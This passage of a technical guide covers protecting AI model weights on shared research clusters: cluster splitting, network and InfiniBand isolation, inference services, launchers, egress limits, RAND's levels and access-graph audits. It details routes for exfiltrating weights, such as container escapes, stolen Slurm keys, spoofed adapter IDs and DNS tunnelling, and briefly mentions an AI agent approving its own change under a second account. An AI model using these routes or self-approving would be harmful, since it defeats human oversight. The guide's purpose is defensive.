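The decision should depend on what an intruder would gain from one compromised job. On a node that three open research projects share, the intruder might get unpublished code and results, a risk most laboratories would accept to use their GPUs fully. Even if the 200 people get along well, the weights of the restricted model are too valuable to expose to that risk.

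### Placing the example cluster's teams

The operators should split the example cluster into two Slurm clusters, one restricted and one open, each with its own controller, login nodes and key. A key copied from an open node would then not work on the restricted cluster, so root access on that node would no longer be enough to submit a job as Ana.

Pretraining's 64 nodes belong in the restricted cluster permanently. They already have their own partition and storage keys, so the division leaves no more of their GPUs idle than before. The evaluators are harder to place because they need many nodes for short periods. Suppose they test the restricted model on 20 nodes for three days out of every ten, and other jobs are always waiting for free GPUs:

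| Arrangement | Calculation | Average GPUs idle |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nodes permanently reserved for restricted evaluation | 160 GPUs idle 70% of the time | 112 |
| 20 nodes borrowed from the open cluster for each round | 800 GPU-hours lost every ten days | 3 |
| No two projects share an open node | 25 projects, 3.5 spare GPUs each | 88 |
| No two users share an open node | 60 active users, 3.5 spare GPUs each | 210 |

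These numbers are illustrative, and a site should replace them with figures from its own job records. The 800 GPU-hours are the sum of 480, assuming that half of each node's GPUs sit idle for six hours while earlier jobs finish, and 320, assuming that operators rebuild each node twice, at an hour each time. In the last two rows, each project or user is assumed to leave between zero and seven GPUs unused on one node, with every number equally likely. A project with many small jobs waiting would fill some of those gaps itself.

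Borrowing open nodes is the best choice for restricted evaluation. The operators reserve 20 open nodes for themselves, rebuild them from the restricted cluster's image and add them to a partition with `OverSubscribe=EXCLUSIVE`. After the evaluation, they wipe the nodes and return them.

Rebuilding doesn't remove malicious firmware that someone installed while the node was in the open cluster. A site that can't tolerate this risk should reserve the 20 nodes permanently and accept the 112 idle GPUs. An evaluator's job that gains root could also take the restricted cluster's key and act as Ana, but the evaluators can already read the released weights of the same model.

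The 25 projects and the evaluators' work on open models can share nodes in the open cluster. Keeping the projects on separate nodes would leave 88 of its 512 GPUs idle, about 17%, to protect work that is much less valuable. AI agents and code from outside should run in small virtual machines on this cluster. If the laboratory ever rents GPUs to an outside company, that company should get its own nodes and control plane.

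Running two clusters takes more staff time, but operators can build both from the same configuration repository and try each upgrade on the open cluster first. A site that uses only Kubernetes can make the same division with two Kubernetes clusters. Either way, the two clusters still share network switches, monitoring and the machines' management hardware.

### Denying network traffic by default

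By default, every pod in a Kubernetes cluster can connect to every other pod, whatever their namespaces. If a researcher starts a notebook server without a password in `proj-vision`, a job in any other project can use it. This policy limits pods in `proj-vision` to connections within their namespace and to the cluster's name service:

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
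  namespace: proj-vision
  name: own-namespace-only
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes: ["Ingress", "Egress"]
  ingress:
  - from:
    - podSelector: {}
  egress:
  - to:
    - podSelector: {}
  - to:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels:
          kubernetes.io/metadata.name: kube-system
      podSelector:
        matchLabels:
          k8s-app: kube-dns
    ports:
    - {protocol: UDP, port: 53}
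    - {protocol: TCP, port: 53}
```

Jobs that use object storage need another rule for its address. Like RBAC rules, network policies only add permissions, so a second, broader policy in the namespace can undo this one. This is easy to do by mistake with an empty `namespaceSelector`, which matches every namespace.

The Kubernetes API server accepts network policies even if the cluster's network plugin doesn't support them, in which case they have no effect. An operator should therefore test the policy by starting a small web server in `proj-vision` and trying to connect to it. The connection should fail from another project and succeed from inside `proj-vision`.

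Slurm has no equivalent of Kubernetes network policies. A server that a researcher starts in a Slurm job is usually reachable from every other job on the network, so it needs its own password. The operators also need a firewall between the restricted and open clusters.

### InfiniBand partition keys

Those firewalls and network policies don't cover direct-memory traffic, which bypasses the kernel. On an InfiniBand network, partitions separate this traffic. A central program, the subnet manager, assigns each network adapter to one or more partitions, and the adapters and switches drop packets that don't match these assignments.

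Every packet carries a 16-bit partition key. The lower 15 bits identify the partition, and the top bit shows whether the sender is a full or limited member. Full members can communicate with everyone in the partition, but limited members can communicate only with full members. Every device belongs to the default partition because the subnet manager uses that partition to reach them. Its key is `0x7fff` for limited members and `0xffff` for full members.

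Giving a tenant its own partition therefore achieves little if its nodes remain full members of the default one. Nanos and colleagues tested a provider that had created a new partition but left the default, `0xffff`, active. One query returned 532 hostnames and endpoints, some of which identified other customers. The test probably dates from November 2025, because the provider later disputed a published finding about visible endpoints from a test completed that month. On another cluster, the testers could discover 80 nodes on the network, even though their own four couldn't reach each other with InfiniBand's version of ping.

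NVIDIA recommends one partition per tenant and limited membership of the default partition for all end nodes. The example cluster needs four partitions:

| Partition | Full members | Limited members |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Subnet manager | All other devices |
| Restricted | Nodes in the restricted cluster | None |
| Open | Nodes in the open cluster | None |
| Storage | Storage servers | All 128 GPU nodes |

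GPU nodes can reach the storage servers through the last partition but can't use it to reach each other. When the operators lend a node to the restricted cluster, they also have to change its partition.

NVIDIA says that the hardware enforces these keys even against someone with root on a server. But when Oracle began renting out InfiniBand clusters, it found that a customer with root could still get around them. The subnet manager assigns partitions by an adapter's hardware identifier, and the customer could change that identifier to match another customer's. Oracle now records every adapter's identifier at the factory and gives the subnet manager a complete map of the network. If an identifier appears at the wrong switch port, the subnet manager disables that port.

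An intruder could also pose as the subnet manager and reassign partitions. A management key prevents this, because devices reject changes from anyone who doesn't have it. Oracle uses a different key for each device and replaces the keys daily. It also configures the adapters to block management commands from customers' machines. Operators can do this on NVIDIA adapters by setting `SM_DISABLE=1`.

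All this takes specialist knowledge, and NVIDIA acknowledges that many sites leave the features unused. Its management software now includes ready-made security profiles, which the company says cut the work from hours or days to minutes. According to NVIDIA's security guide, InfiniBand keys are access tokens and are not used for encryption, although the company's announcement of the profiles describes tenants as "cryptographically" separated. Anyone who can capture traffic at a switch may therefore be able to read it.

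### Isolated fast networking under Kubernetes

Slingshot, the network in Isambard-AI and many other supercomputers, has numbered virtual networks that work much like InfiniBand partitions. The driver on each node controls which virtual networks a program may use by checking its Linux user or group ID. This check works under Slurm but fails under Kubernetes, where containers may all run as the same user and a program can sometimes change its user ID inside the container.

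Friese, Eleliemy and colleagues (2025) solved this in *Closing the HPC-Cloud Convergence Gap* by having the driver check the container's network namespace, a kernel feature that the program inside can't change. A job requests isolation with the annotation `vni: "true"`. Kubernetes then reserves a virtual network for the job, and a plugin gives each of its containers access. When the job ends, the system waits 30 seconds before reusing the network's number, so a container that is slow to stop can't end up on another job's network.

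In tests on two nodes, communication was within 1% of its speed without Kubernetes. Starting and removing jobs took 3.5% longer when the number of new jobs rose gradually, and 1.6% longer when 500 arrived at once.

Watson and colleagues reproduced the design on Isambard-AI. Small messages took about 3.11 microseconds under Kubernetes and 2.22 microseconds without it. Turning isolation on added no measurable delay. Large messages still reached the network's full 200 gigabits per second, which matters more for most training jobs. A third container failed to connect even when the team gave it the network number and service ID of two others.

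The design isn't ready for routine use, though. Jobs that use the fast network have to mount libraries from the node, so their namespace needs the Privileged Pod Security level. Each isolated pod needs a hardware slot on a network card, and each card has only three. Finished workflows kept their virtual networks until someone deleted them, so Watson and colleagues had to add an expiry time to avoid running out. The design also depends on a device-management program that hasn't been updated for more than a year.

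Jobs on this system are isolated only if they carry the annotation, and researchers will forget to add it. Watson and colleagues use an admission policy to add it automatically to one type of job. A production cluster would need to do the same for every type of job that can use the network.

### Management networks and shared monitoring

Most servers contain a small separate computer, the baseboard management controller (BMC), which lets operators restart or reinstall the machine remotely even when its operating system has failed. Anyone who can log in to a node's BMC can start the node from a different operating system and bypass all its security settings. Nanos and colleagues found providers whose customers could reach the network that connects the BMCs.

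On the example cluster, no job or login node should be able to connect to a BMC. The BMCs also shouldn't be able to connect to each other, because someone with root on a node can often change the settings of that node's BMC.

NVIDIA's BlueField network cards run their own Linux system and often enforce the firewall between tenants. By default, they trust the server they are plugged into, so root on that server may be able to change the firewall. Reinstalling the server's operating system doesn't reset the card. Nanos and colleagues recommend closing the server's connection to the card at `/dev/rshim0` and reinstalling the card's software whenever a node changes tenants. The example cluster's operators should do the same each time they lend a node to the restricted cluster.

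Monitoring systems can expose every tenant at once because they collect data from all of them. One provider gave each customer a separate dashboard in Grafana, a program that displays measurements and logs. Every dashboard used the same credential for Prometheus, the database that held the data, and that credential could read everything in the database. Nanos and colleagues used the credential to query Prometheus directly and found data from banks, telecoms companies and a national intelligence agency. The data included project names, pod names and the space used in each directory.

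An intruder could use similar data on the example cluster to learn where the restricted checkpoints are and when a new one appears. Logs can be more sensitive still, because programs sometimes print access keys or parts of their data. The restricted cluster should therefore have its own monitoring database and log store, with credentials that don't exist anywhere in the open cluster.

The 25 open projects can share a database if a program in front of it checks who sends each query and limits the query to data from the sender's project. An operator should test this by using the credential from one project's dashboard to request another project's logs directly.

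## Letting people run jobs on model weights without letting them copy the weights

Ben's evaluation job gets the released weights with a credential that only permits reading. But Ben chooses the program that the job runs, so he can also have it send a copy somewhere else. The same goes for Ana's training run, and for anyone who fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. Written out, the argument has five premises:

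1. The job has to load the weights in a usable form.
2. The user chooses the code that the job runs.
3. The job runs under an identity that may read the weights.
4. Code that can read data can write it somewhere else.
5. The user can collect the data from there.

If all five premises are true, anyone allowed to run the job can also copy the weights, regardless of the official access list. To allow the job but prevent copying, operators have to make at least one premise false.

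Many jobs don't need direct access to the weights. An evaluator mostly needs the model's answers, which a server can supply. Training and fine-tuning do need access, because the GPUs have to compute with the actual numbers. Encryption doesn't change this, and confidential computing helps only if the protected environment runs only programs that someone has approved in advance.

Operators can make the second premise false by letting only reviewed code read the weights. Without that restriction, running Ben's jobs under a service account doesn't help, because he can run any program under that account and so has the same access to the weights as before.

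On an ordinary computer, a job that can read the weights can also copy them. A read-only volume stops the job from changing the weights, but the job needs somewhere to write its results, and it can write the weights there too. Operators therefore have to restrict how data leaves the cluster, by closing some routes and slowing transfers over the rest.

| Control | Premise it attacks | Work it permits | Work it hinders |
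|---|---|---|---|
| Inference service | The job loads the weights | Testing answers, reading some internal values | New inference code, direct study of the weights |
| Launcher for reviewed code | The user chooses the code | Fine-tuning, long training runs | Quick changes |
| Approved images only | The user chooses the code, in part | Anything that uses standard software | Trying new packages |
| No interactive shell | The user chooses the code, in part | Batch jobs | Live debugging |
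| No internet access | The user can collect the copy | Work with local data and packages | Downloads, outside tracking services |
| Limit on outgoing data | The user can collect the copy | Exporting scores, text and small plots | Exporting large results |
| Smaller model | The job loads the restricted weights | Most debugging and many new methods | Studying behaviour that only large models show |

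### An inference service in place of the file

An inference service is a program that keeps the model loaded and answers requests over the network. On the example cluster, the operators would move the credential for the released weights out of `eval-restricted` into a new namespace where no evaluator can create pods. The model servers would run there, on the 20 nodes that the restricted cluster borrows for each evaluation round. Ben's test program sends prompts and gets text back. It doesn't need the weights or a GPU, so it can run in the open cluster and reach the servers through a single opening in the firewall. If a hostile package takes over his job, it gets a key that lets it query the model but not read the weights.

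This also makes some evaluations safer to run. Tests of coding ability execute programs the model wrote, and those programs shouldn't run in a container that has the weights mounted.

Model servers can include functions for loading files, attaching extra components or debugging, and the operators should turn off any that the evaluators don't need. Anyone who can change a server's image or its start-up command can still copy the weights, so those changes need a second person's approval.

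People may also be able to reconstruct part of a model from its answers, or train a cheaper imitation on them. Nobody knows how far this can go. Sella Nevo, who co-wrote a RAND study of weight security, said in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, that some experts consulted for the study thought extracting a whole model would be trivial, while others thought it mathematically impossible. Nevo also pointed out that someone inside a company's network may be able to send queries much faster than an outside customer, and with less monitoring. The internal service should therefore limit and log each user's queries, as a public one would.

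Interpretability researchers, who study how a model works internally, often need activations as well as text. Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes as it processes its input. A service can return these too, but they take up a lot of space. If the restricted model represents each token (a word or part of a word) with 16,384 numbers at each layer, one layer's activations for a million tokens take up about 33 GB. Some methods need a billion tokens, which would take up 33 TB. The activations therefore have to stay in the restricted cluster, and the researchers have to run their analysis there.

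Activations can also reveal weights. If a service returns the activations entering and leaving a simple layer for enough different inputs, a user can solve for that layer's weights. Reviewers should decide which layers the service exposes and how much it returns to each person.

### A launcher for jobs that need the weights

Fine-tuning can't work through a text service. Suppose five researchers want to fine-tune the restricted model on medical questions. The operators can give them a launcher, a program that submits jobs on their behalf and decides what those jobs may run. A request might look like this:

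```yaml
job:      finetune
model:    m400-release/2026-12-01
code:     4be1c0d9      # a commit in the reviewed repository
dataset:  medical-qa-v3
nodes:    8
settings: {learning_rate: 0.00001, epochs: 2}
```

The launcher checks that the sender is allowed to run this type of job and that somebody other than the code's author approved the commit. It then fetches the code directly from the repository, fills in a fixed job description and submits the job under a separate identity, `m400-tune`, which is the only one that can read the weights. The fine-tuned model is as sensitive as the original, so it goes into a directory that the five researchers can't read, and they use it through the inference service.

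Under Kubernetes, the launcher's service account would be the only one allowed to create Jobs in the restricted namespace. Under Slurm, the launcher can be a program that researchers may run as another Linux user:

```text
%tuning  login01=(m400-tune) NOPASSWD: /usr/local/sbin/submit-tune ""
```

The empty quotation marks stop them from adding arguments, so the program reads the request from its standard input. Slurm will record `m400-tune` as the owner of every job, so the launcher must log who requested each one, using the name that `sudo` supplies.

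A launcher can't protect the weights if its settings can contain code. Some training frameworks let a configuration file name any function for the program to call. Environment variables are a risk too, as in the NVIDIA toolkit flaw. Model and dataset files in Python's pickle format can run code when a program loads them, whereas the safetensors format stores only data. The launcher should accept a short list of settings, check each value, and reject everything else.

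Allowing only approved images is a weaker version of the same idea. It keeps out malicious software from public registries, but nearly every machine-learning image contains Python, so a user who can set the command can still run any program. An admission policy can forbid users to set the command, but it would also have to deal with environment variables, start-up hooks, health checks that run commands, and volumes mounted over the program's files. Having the launcher write the whole job description is easier to get right.

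If Ben can open an interactive shell inside a restricted job, he can run code that nobody has reviewed. In Kubernetes, withholding `pods/exec` prevents this. In Slurm, blocking SSH and interactive jobs isn't enough, because the owner of a running batch job can use `srun` to start another program inside it. With a launcher, the job's owner is `m400-tune`, so the researchers can't do this. They can still read the job's log, which could be used to copy out weights, so the launcher should cap its size. Crash dumps may contain the program's memory, including the weights, so they should go in a restricted directory.

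RAND (2024) describes another way to allow fine-tuning, in which researchers can use the model only through two functions. The first takes inputs and returns the output of the model's final layer. The researcher's own code measures the error in that output and sends corrections, called gradients, to the second function, which passes them back through the model. This lets the researcher invent new training objectives without direct access to the weights. The functions have to be narrow. RAND warns that code for reading a single weight by its position would let someone extract all the weights by calling it repeatedly, and that engineers could easily abuse a service that runs the model with any loss function they supply.

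The drawback is traffic. At 16,384 two-byte numbers per token, a batch of four million tokens sends about 131 GB in each direction per training step. That rules it out for pretraining, but it could work for a small fine-tuning job with far fewer tokens per step.

### Restricted nodes without internet access

A job that can reach the internet can upload the weights to any of millions of addresses, so the simplest rule for the restricted cluster is to allow no outside connections. Researchers then need local copies of packages and datasets, and a local replacement for any outside experiment-tracking service. Evaluations in which the model browses the web can still work if the browser runs elsewhere and exchanges only text with the model server.

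Two gaps are common. The first is DNS, which jobs usually need to find other machines. If the DNS server forwards unknown names to the internet, a program can send data out by hiding it in the names it looks up, so the restricted cluster's server should answer only for internal names. The second is shared storage. If restricted nodes can write to `/lustre/open`, a job can leave a copy of the weights there for anyone to collect through the open cluster. Restricted nodes should mount that directory read-only and send results out through one monitored route.

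### Smaller models for open experiments

Most bugs in training code don't depend on the size of the model, so the pretraining team can keep a version with 8 billion parameters for debugging, built from the same code and trained on public data. Its weights take up 16 GB, so researchers can run it on one GPU in the open cluster, with a shell, a debugger and any package they like. Once the code works, they send it to the launcher.

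Some results won't carry over, because large models do things that small ones can't, and some faults appear only on hundreds of GPUs. The team should also train the small model separately, because training it to imitate the restricted model's answers, known as distillation, could pass on some of the capabilities the operators are trying to protect.

### What this means for each team

| Work | Arrangement | Who can still copy the weights |
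|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Inference service, with test programs in the open cluster | People who can change the server |
| Interpretability | Activation service, and a launcher for large analyses | People who can change the server, or an author and a reviewer acting together |
| Fine-tuning | Launcher | An author and a reviewer acting together |
| Pretraining | Small model for debugging, launcher for long runs | A few people with direct access, or an author and a reviewer acting together |

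Operators with root on the restricted nodes belong in every row.

Pretraining is the hardest case because Ana's team constantly changes its code, and someone has to inspect a run on 512 GPUs when it stalls at night. The team could run long jobs under a separate identity, `m400-train`, so that Ana no longer owns the checkpoints. Perhaps four of the 12 researchers could request direct access for a few hours when something breaks. On most days, this would barely affect the other eight.

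A review only works if the reviewer reads the code and would notice if it copied the weights. An AI agent that approves its own change under a second account has not provided an independent review. The launcher suits agents that only need to start jobs, because it lets them choose only from the listed settings.

### How long a copy would take

Model weights are large, so a limit on outgoing traffic can make stealing them slow. Sending the restricted model's 800 GB takes about 18 hours at 100 megabits per second and about 74 days at 1 megabit per second.

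Linux can apply such a limit on the gateway between the restricted cluster and everything else, where `ext0` is the outward-facing connection:

```bash
tc qdisc add dev ext0 root tbf rate 1mbit burst 32kbit latency 400ms
```

The bandwidth limit has to be set on the gateway, because an intruder with root on a GPU node could remove a limit set on that node. One megabit per second is fast enough for a terminal session and tables of scores, but a notebook full of plots will load very slowly.

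74 days is too optimistic, because a thief can take a 4-bit version, which is only 200 GB. Part of the model may also be enough. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for any one token, and RAND suggests that even a quarter of such a model might give a thief dangerous capabilities.

| What leaves | Size | At 100 megabits per second | At 1 megabit per second | At 8 GB per year |
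|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights | 800 GB | 18 hours | 74 days | 100 years |
| A 4-bit version | 200 GB | 4.4 hours | 19 days | 25 years |
| A quarter of the 4-bit version | 50 GB | 67 minutes | 4.6 days | 6 years |

A thief who already has a similar model needs to copy even less data. If a laboratory fine-tunes a model that anyone can download, the changes may fit in about a gigabyte, which takes a little over two hours to transfer at 1 megabit per second.

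The calculation also fails if there are several exits. If the operators limit each of the 20 evaluation nodes to 1 megabit per second, rather than limiting their total, a program that uses all 20 can send out the 50 GB in under six hours. The object store, login nodes, monitoring system and backups are exits too, and each one that bypasses the gateway needs its own limit.

A limit of 1 megabit per second slows the laboratory's own transfers of the model to a second data centre as much as it slows theft, so the operators have to make an exception for them. Over a 100-gigabit connection, that exception lets out the whole model in about a minute. RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve each intentional copy. The fast route should be open only for the approved transfer to the approved destination.

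Limiting transfer speed slows theft but doesn't prevent it, so operators also need an alarm that can catch a slow theft before it finishes. The alarm needs to track how much data each identity transfers over weeks, as well as its speed at any moment. Someone who steals 50 GB over three months sends about half a gigabyte a day, which a log of unusually fast transfers would miss.

### RAND's recommendations

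RAND based its recommendations on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. The third level covers organised criminals and insiders, so it is the natural choice for the example cluster.

At that level, the weights are stored in a few centrally managed places, and researchers can't make additional copies. Even people with authorized access can't read the weights directly on a connected machine. They instead use a reviewed interface, like the inference service above, or run their own code on a server that limits the code's output, or work in a room with an isolated network, where no storage device may be brought in or out. RAND suggests letting at most 100 people use the limited-output server, 50 use the isolated room and 20 make copies.

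RAND suggests limiting the total data leaving the limited-output server each year to less than 1% of the size of the weights. For the restricted model, that limit is 8 GB, as shown in the last column of the table. RAND also advises calculating from the 4-bit size of the weights and then assuming that the useful part is at least ten times smaller than that, so a careful operator would set the limit far below 8 GB.

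RAND also gives an example in which each researcher gets a quota of 1 GB a month, with at most 50 accounts. The two suggestions are inconsistent. Fifty full quotas come to 600 GB a year, and 50 people, or one thief with 50 stolen accounts, could take the 4-bit version of the restricted model in four months. It is safer to set the yearly total first and divide it among the accounts.

One reason to let fewer people read the weights is that the chance of a leak climbs quickly with the number of people who can. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo imagines a company that is 98% sure of each of 50 employees. If all 50 can read the weights, the chance that none of them leaks the weights is 0.98^50, or about 36%. By the same calculation, it would be 43% for the 42 people who could read the restricted model's weights under the earlier arrangement, and 78% for 12 people. Nevo calls the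 estimate simplistic, and it assumes that people act independently and that nothing else would stop a leak, so I would not rely much on the exact percentages.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about both measures. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Some considered output limits very useful and thought they hardly affected legitimate work, but others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm that work. RAND's levels are informed judgements, and nobody has measured how many thefts they prevent.

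Limits on the amount of data also don't protect small secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's levels to the methods that make models better or cheaper to train. An organisation can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but methods are in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and someone can pass one on in a conversation. The main defence the paper proposes is compartmentalization, dividing up the information so that few people know all of it.

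That conflicts a little with the launcher, since every code review shows the pretraining team's methods to another person. The team should choose reviewers who already know the methods, and keep its code in a separate repository from the fine-tuning code.

### What developers say they have deployed

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has described its controls in the most detail. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company had put "preliminary" limits on the data leaving the environments that hold its weights. Anthropic said it expected the limits to become low enough over time that even an attacker who had broken into much of its systems would find it very difficult to copy a model before someone noticed. It also reported that setting the limits forced it to find out how data was leaving, a benefit any operator would get.

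Neither document gives the limit itself, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation above for Claude.

Anthropic also requires employees who want access to the weights to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. This makes one stolen account much less useful, but an approved employee who can run any code could still copy the weights before the permission expires. Anthropic's plans from October 2024 included research tools "without direct access to model weights", according to its policy page, but the company described those plans as non-binding.

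OpenAI said in October 2023 that outsiders could use its most capable models only through an inference service, and that it shared the weights of unreleased models only with its partner Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. This statement covers customers' access but includes little about employees' access. In August 2024, Nevo said that hundreds of people still had access to the weights even at the companies that took security most seriously.

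### Who counts as an insider

If running jobs can amount to access, the wording of a company's promises about people with access matters a lot. People have disputed that wording in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a public document about the risks of its models.

Under the third level of its policy, Anthropic promised strong protection of the weights against most attackers, including corporate espionage teams. In May 2025, the month it first applied that level to a model, Anthropic changed a footnote to exclude "sophisticated insiders" from this promise. Previously, it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. The footnote defined a sophisticated insider as one who has, or can request, "access to systems that process model weights".

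The wording mattered because, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic had committed under the policy to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level.

The post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that because Anthropic runs its models in other companies' data centres, its weights can be no safer than those companies make them. A provider's espionage team, with an executive's support, could get physical access to the machines. The post interprets Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as a promise to withstand such an attack, considers it unlikely that Anthropic could, and concludes that the company was probably breaking the policy.

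One way to resolve this would be to count the providers' staff as insiders, since they have access to systems that process the weights. The critics found that reading unnatural. It would exclude perhaps two or three thousand people from the promise, while readers of the policy had expected it to exclude 50 to 100.

In the discussion that followed, an Anthropic employee read "sophisticated insiders" more narrowly, as people with authorized access to the weights themselves. On that reading, the policy does cover attacks by data-centre workers who can touch the machines but lack that authorization, and the employee believed the company was well protected against them. The employee couldn't explain why the footnote said "systems" and offered to argue for clearer wording. Another participant defended the providers, citing Amazon's servers, which Amazon designed so that none of its own staff can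 access customers' data. An outside security firm had found no gaps in that claim. The critics answered that there is a long history of people extracting secrets from hardware they can work on undisturbed.

The critics are right about the wording, because access to a machine that processes the weights is a much broader category than permission to read them. But once Anthropic's side accepted that data-centre workers without authorization were covered, the two sides mainly disagreed about whether such a worker could get the weights out of a running server. Outsiders can't settle that technical question without testing the providers' machines.

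Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, so the disputed footnote belongs to an older version. The question still comes up on any shared cluster. On the example cluster, the broad definition would cover the 12 pretraining researchers, the 30 evaluators who can submit restricted jobs and the 15 operators. The broad definition is better for planning until the launcher and the inference service are in place, because until then most of those 57 people can copy the weights.

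### The cost to research

Some employees RAND interviewed complained, with reason, about the idea of using only approved code. RAND acknowledges that many existing workflows, including popular debugging and interpretability software, give full access to the weights and satisfy none of its three options. Researchers would have to replace those tools or move into the isolated room.

Waiting for approval is the other large drawback. A researcher who changes her fine-tuning code eight times a day and waits half an hour for each approval loses four hours. If she finds most of the bugs on the small model first, she may need only one approval, so the small model helps the launcher's popularity as much as it helps security. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files, which is a sensible way to shorten the queue as long as a person still approves any code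 that can read the weights.

Researchers need time to adjust to output limits. A limit of 8 GB a year, divided among 42 people, gives each person about half a megabyte per day, enough for two or three plots saved as images. Nevo suggests sending out the numbers behind a plot and drawing it on the researcher's own computer. A thousand points take up a few kilobytes, and Nevo argues that people can't take in more than about 100 bits per second. Someone has to build this software, and the operators should have it working before they lower the limit.

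They should also track how long approvals take, because a researcher who waits a day to run a ten-minute job will start asking colleagues for a copy of the weights.

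## Checking who can really reach the weights, and withdrawing access

A colleague who hands over a copy of the weights gives someone access that isn't on any list. Forgotten permissions and unpatched nodes also give people unlisted access. Operators can find most of these routes by drawing a graph of who can reach what.

The check starts with a list of the identities on the cluster (people, groups, service accounts and agents), the credentials, the nodes, and every place that holds weights. An arrow connects one item to another if whoever controls the first can read the second or act as it. Anyone with a path of arrows to the weights has effective access to them.

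A text file is enough to hold the graph. Each line gives the start of an arrow, its end and the reason for it:

```text
person:ben          group:evaluation     member
group:evaluation    ns:eval-restricted   can create Jobs
ns:eval-restricted  store:release        volume claim
person:eli          node:gpu001          may use sudo
person:dana         node:gpu001          container flaw
node:gpu001         key:slurm            file on disk
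key:slurm           person:ana           can submit jobs as her
person:ana          group:weights        member
group:weights       store:train          file permissions
store:release       weights              holds a copy
store:train         weights              holds a copy
```

This program works backwards from the weights and prints the people who can reach them:

```python
from collections import defaultdict

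sources = defaultdict(set)
for line in open("edges.txt"):
    source, target, reason = line.split(maxsplit=2)
    sources[target].add(source)

reach, todo = set(), ["weights"]
while todo:
    for source in sources[todo.pop()] - reach:
        reach.add(source)
        todo.append(source)

people = sorted(x for x in reach if x.startswith("person:"))
print(len(people), *people, sep="\n")
```

From these 11 lines, the program finds four people who can reach the weights. Dana, who leads the vision project, has the longest path. She uses the container flaw to become root on `gpu001`, copies Slurm's key from the disk, submits a job as Ana and reads the checkpoints. To see what patching the flaw would achieve, an operator deletes the line describing it and runs the program again. The program then finds three people.

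### Counting the people on the example cluster

Before the operators split the example cluster in two and set up the inference service, its official access list had 12 names. The 30 evaluators could also create pods in a namespace where the released weights were mounted, and the 15 operators had root, so 57 people could reach the weights. If the nodes also had an unpatched container flaw, the other 143 researchers could follow Dana's path, and all 200 people could reach them.

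The graph also shows people with no account on the cluster. If six help-desk staff can edit groups in the identity provider, any of them could add themselves to `weights`, which brings the full count to 206.

The operators can then work out what each fix achieves, in the order they plan to make them:

| Fix | People removed | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the container flaw on every node | 143 researchers | 63 |
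| Require the model's owner to approve changes to groups that lead to the weights | 6 help-desk staff | 57 |
| Move evaluation to the inference service | 30 evaluators | 27 |
| Split the cluster, and let only five operators become root on the restricted half | 10 operators | 17 |
| Run training through the launcher, with direct access on request for four researchers | 8 researchers | 9 |

A fix can easily leave the path open. The evaluators have a volume claim in `eval-restricted`, and the access control list on `/lustre/m400/release` also names their group. If the operators set up the inference service and remove only the claim, an evaluator can still read the files from a Slurm job, and the third row stays at 57. The operators should rebuild the graph from the live settings after each change, because deleting a line from the file shows only what they meant to do.

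The split does more than its row suggests, because without it the next container flaw would bring the 143 researchers straight back.

The final figure of nine counts only people who can act alone, so it excludes an author and a reviewer who agree to copy the weights. It also excludes anyone who can physically open the machines, and it accounts only for published software flaws. It assumes that the register lists every copy of the model, that nobody has stolen or borrowed a login, and that borrowed nodes come back clean. I would write these limits and assumptions beside the number, because people will quote the number without them.

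Programs that can reach the weights need to be counted separately from people. An AI agent that uses Ana's login doesn't add to the number of people with access, but it can do everything she can, at any hour. A monitoring tool that can read Secrets in every namespace gives whoever controls it a way to reach the weights.

### Gathering the facts

These commands supply most of the arrows:

```bash
getent group weights pretraining evaluation
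kubectl get rolebindings,clusterrolebindings -A -o wide
kubectl get pv -o custom-columns=\
NAME:.metadata.name,NAMESPACE:.spec.claimRef.namespace,HANDLE:.spec.csi.volumeHandle
sacctmgr show associations format=user%20,account%20,partition%15,qos%30
sacctmgr show user format=user%20,adminlevel
scontrol show partition
getfacl -p /lustre/m400 /lustre/m400/train /lustre/m400/release
lctl get_param 'nodemap.*.*'    # on a Lustre server
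exportfs -v                     # on an NFS server
```

`getent` leaves out anyone who has the group as their primary group, so it helps to check a few people with `id`. Learnk8s points out that the member list for a Kubernetes group like `oidc:evaluation` has to come from the identity provider. The Slurm commands show who can run code on which nodes, and therefore who could exploit a flaw there.

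For Kubernetes, the most useful question is who can create anything that starts a pod. Jobs and Deployments do, and so do the job types that many training add-ons define for themselves. This loop lists everything an evaluator can create in any namespace:

```bash
for ns in $(kubectl get namespaces -o name | cut -d/ -f2); do
  for type in $(kubectl api-resources --verbs=create --namespaced -o name); do
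    kubectl auth can-i create "$type" -n "$ns" \
      --as=test --as-group=oidc:evaluation --quiet && echo "$ns $type"
  done
done
```

It makes over a thousand requests and takes a few minutes. *Kubernetes RBAC* (wakeward, 2024) suggests a quicker way, which is to run `kubectl auth can-i --list` in each namespace. That list can be incomplete if the cluster also uses an outside service, called a webhook, to authorize requests alongside RBAC, as managed cloud clusters often do. In *Fun with Kubernetes Authz*, raesene (2024) set up a small webhook that let a user called jane read pods. `--list` didn't show that permission and printed only a warning that the list might be incomplete, while `can-i get pods` returned "yes".

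Cloud permissions can give someone access to a cluster without appearing in any RBAC role. NCC Group found that a Google Cloud role meant for security reviewers gave its holders more access inside Kubernetes clusters than it should have. Operators of a managed cluster need to add the cloud provider's access settings to the graph.

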